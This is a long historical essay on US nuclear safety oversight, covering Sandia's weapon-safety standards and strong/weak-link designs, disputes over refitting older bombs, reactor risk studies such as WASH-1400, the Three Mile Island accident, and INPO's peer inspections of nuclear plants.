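Weapon specifications in the mid-1960s typically limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion from failed components to one in a million, without defining whether the limit applied per weapon or per accident. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, reports that this ambiguity worried Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, Sandia's government sponsor. If the figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a risk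 of about one in a hundred, which no official could defend in public. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million per accident.

Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set two limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. In normal conditions, meaning the storage, handling and flight that a weapon is supposed to survive in working order, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For 10,000 weapons, that is a combined chance of one in 100,000. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident.

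A separate rule that April covered the chemical explosive around the core. In normal use this explosive squeezes the core from all sides. A bullet or a crash would probably set it off at one point, making the squeeze lopsided. The "one-point safety" rule required that if this happened, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million. The shape and materials of the nuclear parts had to guarantee this without any safety device.

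Engineers could not show from operating experience that a weapon met these limits. By the rule of three, confirming the limit of one in a million per accident would take three million crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion. Confirming the limit of one in a billion per weapon lifetime under normal conditions would take three billion lifetimes without one, or the full lifetimes of 300,000 stockpiles of 10,000 weapons. Designers checked one-point safety with experiments and computer simulations, but the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) notes that the three-dimensional programs still relied on gross approximations.

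The other way to get a number was to combine the failure rates of components. William Stevens, who ran Sandia's safety department from 1968 until he retired in 1985, distrusted the results. Military contractors were producing probabilities such as one in a hundred billion, although nobody had the data to support them. His staff tried their own analysis on the wiring of an imaginary electric stove, whose switches resembled those of an early nuclear weapon. They chose a stove so that an outside programmer could work on it without a security clearance. Trial runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer indicated that there were far too many possible paths to failure to examine. Stevens and his counterpart at Sandia's Livermore branch then agreed not to attach probabilities to their safety analyses.

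Walske wrote in his covering letter that, as he understood it, the limits would add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon. That could be true only if existing designs already met the limits, and nobody had shown that they did.

### A department that could advise but not forbid

Sandia raised nuclear safety to department level in July 1968. Stevens asked for about half a dozen technical staff and two years of funding. In return, management could disband his group if it failed to find a way to make weapons safer by orders of magnitude. The department did not report to the groups that designed weapons, though both were under the same vice president.

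Stevens held that safety was the job of the engineers who designed each weapon and of the managers above them, up to Sandia's president. He rejected some senior managers' descriptions of his department as Sandia's conscience or its police. His staff would invent safer designs, argue for them and give advice. None of the department's three divisions was responsible for certifying that a weapon was safe. This probably made the designers easier to work with, but it also meant that the department had no stop authority.

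The military was the customer, and it had most of the power outside the laboratory too. Committees from the armed services reviewed each weapon system, usually under a chairman from the service that would use it. The Atomic Energy Commission had one vote, and Sandia's engineers attended as non-voting advisers, but they could persuade a member to write a minority opinion. Stevens counts about 50 minority opinions between 1960 and 1975, more than 90 per cent of them from the Commission's member.

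A minority opinion could be effective if its author persisted. In a review of the Polaris submarine missile that began in 1970, the Commission's member, Richard Shay, argued that a knowledgeable crewman could get through the metal shields around the launch circuits and fire a missile. The other members who had agreed with him withdrew their support when the Navy proposed quick remedies. Shay arranged a demonstration of how easily the shields could be cut, and the Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars.

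A 1972 dispute over the Army's Safeguard anti-missile system showed that Walske's 1968 numerical targets had little influence. An Army safety committee, advised by a Sandia engineer, found that the equipment connecting the warhead to the missile would not reliably prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident. The project office appealed to Walske and proposed a weaker numerical target than his. When he asked whether anyone could support even that figure, nobody answered until Stevens said that Sandia's research showed the hardware would behave unpredictably in an accident. The committee's chairman then said that his members used only the qualitative standards in a Pentagon directive and did not recognise Walske's numbers.

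Walske ordered a special assessment, and a Sandia analyst found that a single electrical fault could set off the launch circuits of one of the system's two missiles. The Army corrected this flaw. There was no time to fix some other weaknesses before deployment, so a new rule kept crews from connecting the warhead until the missile was about to go into its silo. The safety engineers won here because Walske had written the limits himself and could give orders to the Army.

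### Designing for a predictable failure

The department succeeded because its engineers stopped asking how a complicated circuit would behave in a fire and looked for a design whose behaviour they could state in advance and then demonstrate. Stevens wanted to be able to put the safety parts on a table, say what each would do, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong.

Tests on burned components had shown that ordinary circuits could not be relied on in a fire. When Sandia's staff heated the plastic insulation that normally separates wires, it charred and began to conduct electricity, so current could pass between circuits that the designers had isolated. In many older weapons an ordinary 28-volt supply could operate the arming switch, and an aircraft has many wires that carry 28 volts.

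The new design, which the department worked out in 1969, puts the parts needed to fire the weapon inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Current can get in only through two "strong links", tough switches that stay open unless each receives its own signal. One responds to a coded pattern that the crew sends, which a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. The other responds to motion that occurs only in a real flight to the target. Inside the barrier is a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs to fire and that fails at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong links do, disabling the weapon.

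This makes the claim of a one-in-a-million probability easier to test, though it does not prove it. Suppose that each strong link would wrongly let current through in one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both will do so in one accident in a million, and about 3,000 trials of each link could support the one-in-a-thousand figure. The weak point is the assumption of independence. At Goldsboro, the break-up of the aircraft had defeated two safety mechanisms at once, so the two strong links respond to different kinds of signal.

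### The Fowler letter

The first bomb with the new system entered the stockpile in 1977. Thousands of older weapons still lacked it, many of them on aircraft kept fuelled and ready to take off at short notice.

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had decided that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious danger in a crash or fire. He campaigned for safety reforms, although a few years earlier he had refused to let one of his staff publish a report calling for them because he thought the evidence was too weak. The tests on burned circuits had since supplied better evidence.

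In February 1974 Peurifoy's group proposed a refit of the older bombs to Sandia's senior managers. Two vice presidents led the opposition. They argued that a refit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. After they prevailed, Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, briefed the general in charge of weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission, who took no action.

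On 15 November 1974 Fowler put the warning in writing. He recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next ten years and replace four others. Until then, he wrote, the Secretary of Defense should be told of the risk, and the weapons should stand alert only on missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". He explained that aircraft weapons came first because of their history of accidents and the frequency of incidents involving the arming switch. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces the text.

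Sandia set up an exhibit of burned and crushed weapon parts to support the letter. By Stevens's account, the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, Donald Cotter, and the general from the Commission became so angry at the briefing that their comments "defied reason". The official response was detailed studies of each weapon. Stevens, who sided with Sandia, calls these mostly delaying actions, though he praises the technical quality of the main one.

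According to a 1987 history by Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel who had joined Sandia, those studies gave no way to predict at what point an accident would cause a nuclear explosion, or even to tell how unsafe any weapon was. Senior officials concluded that, since no accidental explosion had occurred, they could continue studying the problem and improve safety gradually as better weapons arrived, though one could also conclude from the same result that the whole stockpile needed replacing. The Pentagon accepted the case for changes in principle in 1979 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

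Some of the objections were reasonable. Refits competed for money with new weapons, and weapons had to come off alert to be refitted. A safer chemical explosive, which would seldom go off in a crash, held only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so using it meant a heavier warhead or a smaller yield. But the expected arrival of new weapons was also a regular excuse for not refitting old ones, some of which stayed in service for many more years.

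### How the missile came off alert

By the late 1980s the dispute centred on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, invited the government's Nuclear Weapons Council to a briefing at Sandia. He sent the invitation through Troy Wade, the acting head of weapons programmes at the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's weapons work. Peurifoy got no reply. That July a review panel under Gordon Moe warned that attention to safety had waned. In early 1989 Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, signed another letter about the problem, which also got no reply. His staff had addressed the draft to the department's undersecretary, but Welber softened the wording and sent it to Wade instead, to protect relations with the people he dealt with most.

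Peurifoy found a way around these officials by chance in April 1989, when Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, visited the laboratory and heard his briefing. Glenn offered to raise the matter with the Secretary of Energy, whom he was about to meet. A year later the laboratory directors told Congress of their concern, and on 25 May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported the dispute. In June the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, ordered the missiles off the alert bombers while a safety study was completed. The study found in July that the missiles' safety was inadequate, and Cheney made the order permanent in December.

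By then about 5,000 people had seen the burned-parts briefing. In a tribute to Peurifoy, Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) asks whether the country would handle a major new safety problem any better.

Congress had meanwhile asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole system. They reported in December 1990 that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. They found a conflict of interest in the review committees, since most members worked for the service that wanted the weapon. The Energy Department, which was meant to balance the military, had gone more than three years without a confirmed head of weapons programmes.

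The Drell panel proposed "red teams" to search for flaws in every weapon. No member could belong to the group developing that weapon, and Los Alamos and Livermore would each lead reviews of the other's designs. This was a practical way around the shortage of independent experts, because each laboratory had staff who knew enough to criticise the other's work and had some reason to do so. If a disagreement persisted, the team could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. The panel also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that in any dispute those who wanted to deploy a weapon would have to show that it was safe.

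### Good defences or good luck

In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan based his pessimistic conclusion partly on the Thule crash. The bomber had been circling over an early-warning radar so that its crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact with the radar meant a Soviet attack or only a fault. The flight was a safeguard against false alarms, but it also created a new way to cause one. Sagan pointed out that if the aircraft had hit the radar, or one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders in the United States would have seen what looked like an attack.

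No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, despite decades of crashes and fires. The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposed new spending on the weapons laboratories, argued that safety improvements to warheads bought far less protection per dollar than other federal safety programmes. The Drell panel itself praised the safety record and the professionalism of the armed services.

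The accidents at Palomares and Thule are direct evidence that one-point safety worked. The chemical explosive went off in two of the bombs at Palomares and in all four at Thule, but none of the six produced a nuclear explosion. Taken alone, though, six successes rule out only failure rates above about 39 per cent, far higher than the one in a million that the rule allowed. The Study Group's comparison has the same weakness, because it depends on a probability that nobody could measure.

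Laboratory tests showed that the existing safety assurances rested on a false assumption about how circuits behave in a fire. Years without an accident would not change that finding, although the older weapons may have been much safer than Peurifoy feared.

Sagan's claim that organisations learn badly from close calls has more direct support, although the record is mixed. The Navy changed Polaris after Shay's demonstration, the Army fixed its launch circuit, and the government quickly modified some nuclear artillery shells in 1990. In the first two cases, somebody could point to a particular fault. But Sandia could say only that nobody knew how the older aircraft weapons would behave in a fire, and officials treated that as a reason for more study.

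The panel's rule on the burden of proof was meant for cases like this, but a senior body had to apply it. A safety committee under the Nuclear Weapons Council had begun work in 1989. Over the next few years the agencies sent progressively less senior people to its meetings, and in 1994 the Council merged it with another committee for efficiency, over the written objection of an original member from the Energy Department.

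## The Atomic Energy Commission and reactor accidents that had never happened

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which sponsored Sandia's work on weapons, also had to judge the safety of civilian reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and, as the NRC's *Our History* explains, gave the AEC the job of both encouraging it and regulating its safety. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulatory half of that job in 1975.)

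Some members of Congress had considered creating separate agencies to promote and regulate nuclear power. But few people understood reactors, and two agencies would have competed to hire them, so the conflict of interest in having one agency do both seemed acceptable. The commissioners leaned towards promotion. Willard Libby, one of the five, told his colleagues in early 1955 that the great danger they faced was that "unnecessary regulation" would end nuclear power before it got started.

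### Accidents on paper

The AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947, when the government owned every American reactor. Edward Teller, who chaired it for six years, later explained that it could not rely on trial and error because a mistake in designing a reactor could endanger a city, whereas a mistake in designing a car might kill ten people. The committee therefore had to test designs on paper. It asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and provide equipment that would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of something worse, and they rejected the analysis if they found a plausible accident that the designer had missed.

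The first engineer on the committee told Teller that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and resigned after one meeting. Teller's friends called the group the Committee for Reactor Prevention, but it could only advise, and the commissioners did not ask it how to balance safety against the needs of the reactor programme.

In 1950 the committee adopted a rule for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

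R = 0.01 × √P,

where R is the radius of the exclusion area in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power, the heat its core produces, in kilowatts. A research reactor of 1,000 kilowatts needed about a third of a mile. A modern power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3,000,000 kilowatts. The square root of that is 1,732, so the radius is about 17 miles and the circle covers some 940 square miles. The area grows in direct proportion to the power, so a reactor twice as large needs twice as much land.

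The rule assumed that nothing would hold the radioactivity in. It worked for government reactors in the desert, but utilities wanted to build near the cities that would buy their electricity. General Electric had found an alternative at West Milton, New York, where it enclosed a naval test reactor in a steel sphere 225 feet across. If a building could hold the steam and gases from an accident, only a small leak would reach the neighbours. Commercial plants followed this approach with containment buildings of steel or concrete.

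The AEC's siting rules of 1962 took the containment building into account. An applicant assumed a large release inside the building and a low leakage rate, then calculated the radiation dose at the site boundary. The exclusion radius was usually less than a mile. While the AEC was drafting the rules, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had succeeded Teller's committee in 1953, objected to putting numbers into a formal regulation before the data had been reviewed critically enough. The AEC issued the rules as an interim guide.

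The containment building was a strong argument that small reactors were safe. By the mid-1960s utilities were ordering much larger ones, and the AEC's advisers realised that a molten core of that size might break through the building. Safety then depended mainly on preventing the core from melting.

### The Fermi reactor

The hardest early licensing decision concerned a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison, wanted to build one cooled by liquid sodium at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo, and name it after Enrico Fermi. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted on 29 November 1955, and nobody had established why its chain reaction had sped up as the fuel got hotter.

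The advisory committee reported on 6 June 1956. It knew of no facts or calculations that showed the reactor to be unsafe, but it lacked enough information to give assurance that the plant could run there without danger to the public. It thought it "impossible to say" whether research would supply that information before the company wanted to start the reactor. One member, Harvey Brooks, put his own confidence in the research at about 95 per cent and that of some colleagues as low as 50 per cent.

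Brooks also wrote a separate letter arguing for a prototype. New technologies always bring surprises, he argued, and many are "matters of apparently trivial detail" that turn out to affect safety. A prototype might reveal questions that people had not thought to investigate through experiments. Bridgman had a similar worry about the atomic bomb, but Brooks proposed a practical remedy in the prototype.

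The committee's report was confidential, and its conclusions became public only because of a dispute over funding. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, defended the slow progress of civilian nuclear power before a congressional subcommittee. He said the company would break ground on 8 August and that he intended to be there, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to issue a permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read out the committee's conclusions to support a request for more research funds. The AEC then refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the report. It sent one to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, but asked him to keep it confidential, and he sent it back.

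The AEC's staff accepted most of the technical doubts but expected research to resolve them. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, with Murray against. The company could build the plant but had to show that it was safe before running it. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily allow construction at that stage, but he feared delaying "a very important program". The condition was real, but it was likely to weaken as the company spent more on the plant and refusing permission to run it became more expensive.

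A week after the decision, the advisory committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to an expanded research programme. People nonetheless often describe the decision as the AEC overruling its experts. The stronger complaint was about secrecy. Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings and proposed dividing it in two. In 1957 Congress required public hearings on power reactors and publication of the advisory committee's reports.

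The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium, and fuel melted in two assemblies. The designers had added the zirconium late, as a safety measure, and it was a very good example of what Brooks meant by a trivial detail. The accident injured nobody and released very little radioactivity, which gave some support to the staff's belief that the plant could contain a partial melt.

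### A worst case without a probability

Private companies wanted protection from lawsuits before they would build reactors. Congress needed to know how much damage an accident might do before it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage in 1957 in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. For a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts, the estimated worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

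No large commercial reactor was operating yet, so the laboratory could not calculate the probability of such an accident, and the AEC polled experts instead. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update of WASH-740. The new estimates were much worse because reactors had grown, and a bigger core holds more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The AEC did not publish a completed update, and the working papers became public only in 1973. Dixy Lee Ray, who then chaired the AEC, called WASH-740 an "albatross around our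 necks". Opponents of nuclear power could cite the estimated deaths, and the AEC could answer only with a poll of experts.

### The hearings on emergency cooling

After a reactor's chain reaction stops, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat at a few per cent of full power, which is enough to melt the core if the cooling water is lost. Large reactors therefore had emergency systems to flood the core if a main pipe broke, but nobody had tried one on a full-sized reactor with a broken pipe.

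In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency cooling water escaped through the break before reaching the simulated core. The AEC argued that the model was too small to represent a real plant. It issued interim standards in June 1971, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based in Massachusetts, challenged them. The hearings that followed ran from January 1972 to the summer of 1973 and produced about 22,000 pages of transcript.

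The hearings came close to the adversarial proceeding that Weinberg was recommending at the time. Under cross-examination, AEC-funded researchers from Oak Ridge and Idaho testified that the computer models were not good enough to support the standards. Internal documents showed that two members of the AEC's own regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against adopting the standards. Outsiders learned of these objections because they could demand documents and question witnesses. But the AEC still made the final decision. In December 1973 it tightened the standards, for example by cutting the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and the plants kept running.

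Five years later, engineers in Idaho simulated a large pipe break on a small working reactor, and the core stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The standards were probably safer than the dissenters had feared. But the AEC had adopted them before it had that evidence, which was the dissenters' objection.

### How to calculate the chance of a meltdown

During the hearings, the AEC commissioned a study that it hoped would replace WASH-740. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. The NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) reports that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Rasmussen's team did not answer to the AEC's regulators or its reactor developers, but most members worked at AEC headquarters, and the agency paying them had a strong interest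 in the results.

The team combined the failure rates of a reactor's parts using probabilistic risk assessment, which begins with an event tree. The analyst starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and considers in turn whether each safety system works or fails. Each combination of outcomes is a branch, and some branches end in a melted core. The analyst calculates the probability of a branch by multiplying the probabilities along it.

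Analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability that a given safety system fails, working backwards from the failure to its causes. Rasmussen's final report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), uses the loss of electric power as an example. The safety systems need alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current for the controls that switch on the alternating current. Losing either one is enough to cause the failure, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. If each is 0.001, the total is 0.002.

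Alternating current can come from the public grid or from the plant's diesel generators, so it is lost only if both fail. Suppose the grid is down in one emergency in 20 and the diesels fail to start in one case in 50. If the two failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities and gets the 0.001 used above. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, the chance of a break together with a loss of all power is 0.0001 × 0.002, or one in five million per year.

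If a single event, such as a flood, disables both the grid and the diesels in one emergency in 200, the chance of losing alternating current rises from 0.001 to about 0.006, and the total from 0.002 to about 0.007. This is a common-cause failure, which Sandia's engineers had designed their two strong links to avoid. At Fukushima an earthquake cut off the grid and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the diesels.

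Rasmussen's team examined one reactor of each of the two main American types and screened thousands of accident paths. It estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way. With 100 reactors, that meant one melt in 200 years on average. The team expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 people would happen at one of the 100 plants once in a million years. The executive summary compared this to the chance of a meteorite killing as many.

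That comparison with meteorites counted only people who would die within about a year, so it left out cancers that would appear later. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the same summary gave 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years.

### What the operating record could support

The reactors that Rasmussen's team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, this showed only that the chance of a melt was below about 1 in 67 per reactor per year. The team used fault trees to reach an estimate 300 times lower, about 1 in 20,000. Confirming that estimate from experience would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a melt.

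After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the report, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis agreed in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were.

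Lewis and colleagues objected to how Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail together. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion tries (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred had a cause that disabled all three, the chance would be one in a million (10⁻⁶). The team had no data to choose between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root, which gives one in a billion (10⁻⁹). An ordinary average of the two is about one in two million, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and they called the one-in-a-trillion figure absurdly low. Where data were this scarce, they would have preferred a range narrow enough to be useful instead of a single number.

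The review group was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, while the report was being finished, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables with a candle he was using to look for air leaks. The fire disabled the emergency cooling on one reactor. The operators improvised another way to get water to the core, and the review group pointed out that the fault trees did not account for such improvisation. Because some errors overstated the risk and others understated it, the group would not say whether the total was too high or too low.

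By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, enough to show that the chance of a serious accident was below 1 in 100 per reactor per year. Naval reactors had run for another 2,000 reactor-years, but Lewis and colleagues doubted that this experience applied to commercial reactors. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, added a footnote doubting that the method could ever give high confidence in an estimate well below the limit established by operating experience. His doubt is hard to answer when the analysis of a system leaves out an unknown number of possible accident sequences.

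Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued instead that Rasmussen's average was probably 12 times too high. The company had worked on Rasmussen's study, so it was hardly neutral, but it too concluded that the study's error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

In 1975 the NRC called the report "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing any endorsement of the executive summary (Hendrie 1979). The NRC no longer considered the report's estimate of overall risk reliable, though it would keep using the method to compare accident paths.

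### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps at Three Mile Island Unit 2 that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The emergency pumps came on as they should have, but the operators cut back the flow because an instrument reading led them to think the system was too full.

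The AEC's hearings had dealt mainly with the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance, continued as a small leak and became serious because of human error. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and inspections did not reflect this. The accident therefore did much to restore the reputation of probabilistic risk assessment.

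The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cast some doubt on Rasmussen's estimate that a reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. By Weinberg's count, light-water reactors had run for about 700 reactor-years by then. The probability of a melt in that time was about 3 per cent on Rasmussen's estimate, and about 16 per cent at the pessimistic end of his range, one in 4,000 per year. One accident cannot settle the matter, but it is more consistent with the wider error bounds that the reviewers wanted than with the original ones. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of five plants advised caution about any estimate below one in 100,000 per year, because the analysis might have missed some risks.

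There had also been a clear warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, wrote a memo urging new instructions for operators, but no new instructions had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. The GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had known of many of the underlying deficiencies for some time but thought most of them unimportant.

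President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It did not blame only the operators. According to Physics Today's summary, it found that their training was deficient, their procedures were unclear, the control room was badly designed, and the organisations involved had failed to learn from earlier incidents.

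Perrow took the same accident as proof that trying harder would not have been enough. Davis-Besse supports Kemeny's view, at least in part, because operators there had faced the same misleading instruments and recovered. Their experience could have been included in the training at Three Mile Island a year before the accident. But the Davis-Besse reactor was at 9 per cent power, which gave its operators much more time to work out what was happening.

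The containment building held in most of the radioactivity. The 1950 rule would have required nearly 17 miles of empty land on every side of a reactor that size, and Harrisburg, the state capital, is about 10 miles from the plant.

By the time of the accident at Three Mile Island, the AEC no longer existed. President Ford had signed the law dividing it on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975, separate from the agency that took over reactor development (Wellock and Boyle 2025). Much of the AEC's staff moved to the NRC. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the NRC still so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first, and quoted an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry. The NRC's habit of labelling safety problems that affected many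 plants "generic" did particular harm, because the agency could then license each plant without solving the problem.

Kemeny's group called for fundamental changes in the organisation, procedures and, "above all", attitudes of both the NRC and the industry. By the end of 1979, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants.

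## How US nuclear operators inspect one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit body in Atlanta, in December 1979. It uses peer evaluation, in which experts from other companies in the industry inspect one company's safety. Kemeny's commission on the Three Mile Island accident had asked the industry to police itself in this way, in addition to stricter federal rules.

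INPO deals with the shortage of reactor experts by borrowing staff from the utilities and by matching industry salaries, which a government agency can rarely do. But its reviews are not fully independent, because its board consists mainly of utility chief executives and the utilities pay for its work. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether a body funded this way can be impartial.

### An evaluation from start to finish

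*Lessons Learned* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, gives a detailed public account of how INPO works. The commission investigated the April 2010 explosion of an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 people, and considered INPO as a model for oil companies. At the time, INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

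An inspection team has about 20 members. Roughly a third are permanent INPO inspectors, and another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other plants for that one inspection, and none of them may work for the utility that owns the site.

The team spends two weeks analysing data the plant sent in advance, then two weeks at the site. Its members look at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. If the timing allows, they also watch the plant start up or shut down. Writing the report takes another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president may take one more. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to prepare by ticking boxes.

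When a plant falls short, the team writes what INPO calls an "area for improvement", which describes the gap and its causes. The plant replies with a plan, and INPO watches the weaker plants more closely or arranges for other utilities to help. INPO also posts lessons, without the plant's name, on a private website for the rest of the industry.

INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. Each November, at a conference for chief executives, INPO's president takes the heads of the utilities into a private room and tells them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. At the conference dinner INPO names only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award. In 2010 about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent had a 2, and most of the others had a 3 or 4.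 A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Outside this circle, only the site's managers and, on limited terms, an insurer see the grades. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and tells it if a particular plant has serious problems. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to talk openly to inspectors, but it also means the public cannot tell a good plant from a bad one.

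INPO now does more monitoring between visits. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, reports that every station has sent INPO a standard set of data for about three years. INPO uses the data to sort stations into four groups by how much attention they need. Just under 70 per cent are in the group that needs the least, and the target is 90 per cent by 2030.

INPO also accredits the utilities' training programmes, the only part of its work directly tied to NRC regulation. Every six years, a panel of five decides whether to renew a programme's accreditation. Three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities, which makes this closer to independent review than the plant evaluations are.

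### Why the utilities comply

INPO has no legal power to close a reactor. Utilities comply partly because each would suffer from an accident at another company's plant.

The Price-Anderson Act limits the nuclear industry's liability, and it now also makes reactor owners share the cost of an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If the damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool pay up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds about $15 billion. A court can add a 5 per cent surcharge, or $7.9 million per reactor, bringing the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

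The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full charge would be spread over nearly seven years. Congress would have to approve any compensation above the overall limit. The act therefore weakens each owner's incentive to prevent a very large accident at its own plant, while giving it a reason to worry about accidents at other owners' plants. Owners pay the same charge for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one. Congress approved the pool in 1975, when the maximum charge was $5 million per reactor, but the utilities did not set up INPO until after Three Mile Island.

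A second kind of insurance does reward good performance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to the plants themselves and losses from long outages. Sites with better INPO grades pay lower premiums. The insurer's staff can read the grades at INPO's office but cannot take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight. None has ever tried, and the Deepwater Horizon commission believed that if one left, the insurer's board would soon discuss cancelling that utility's cover.

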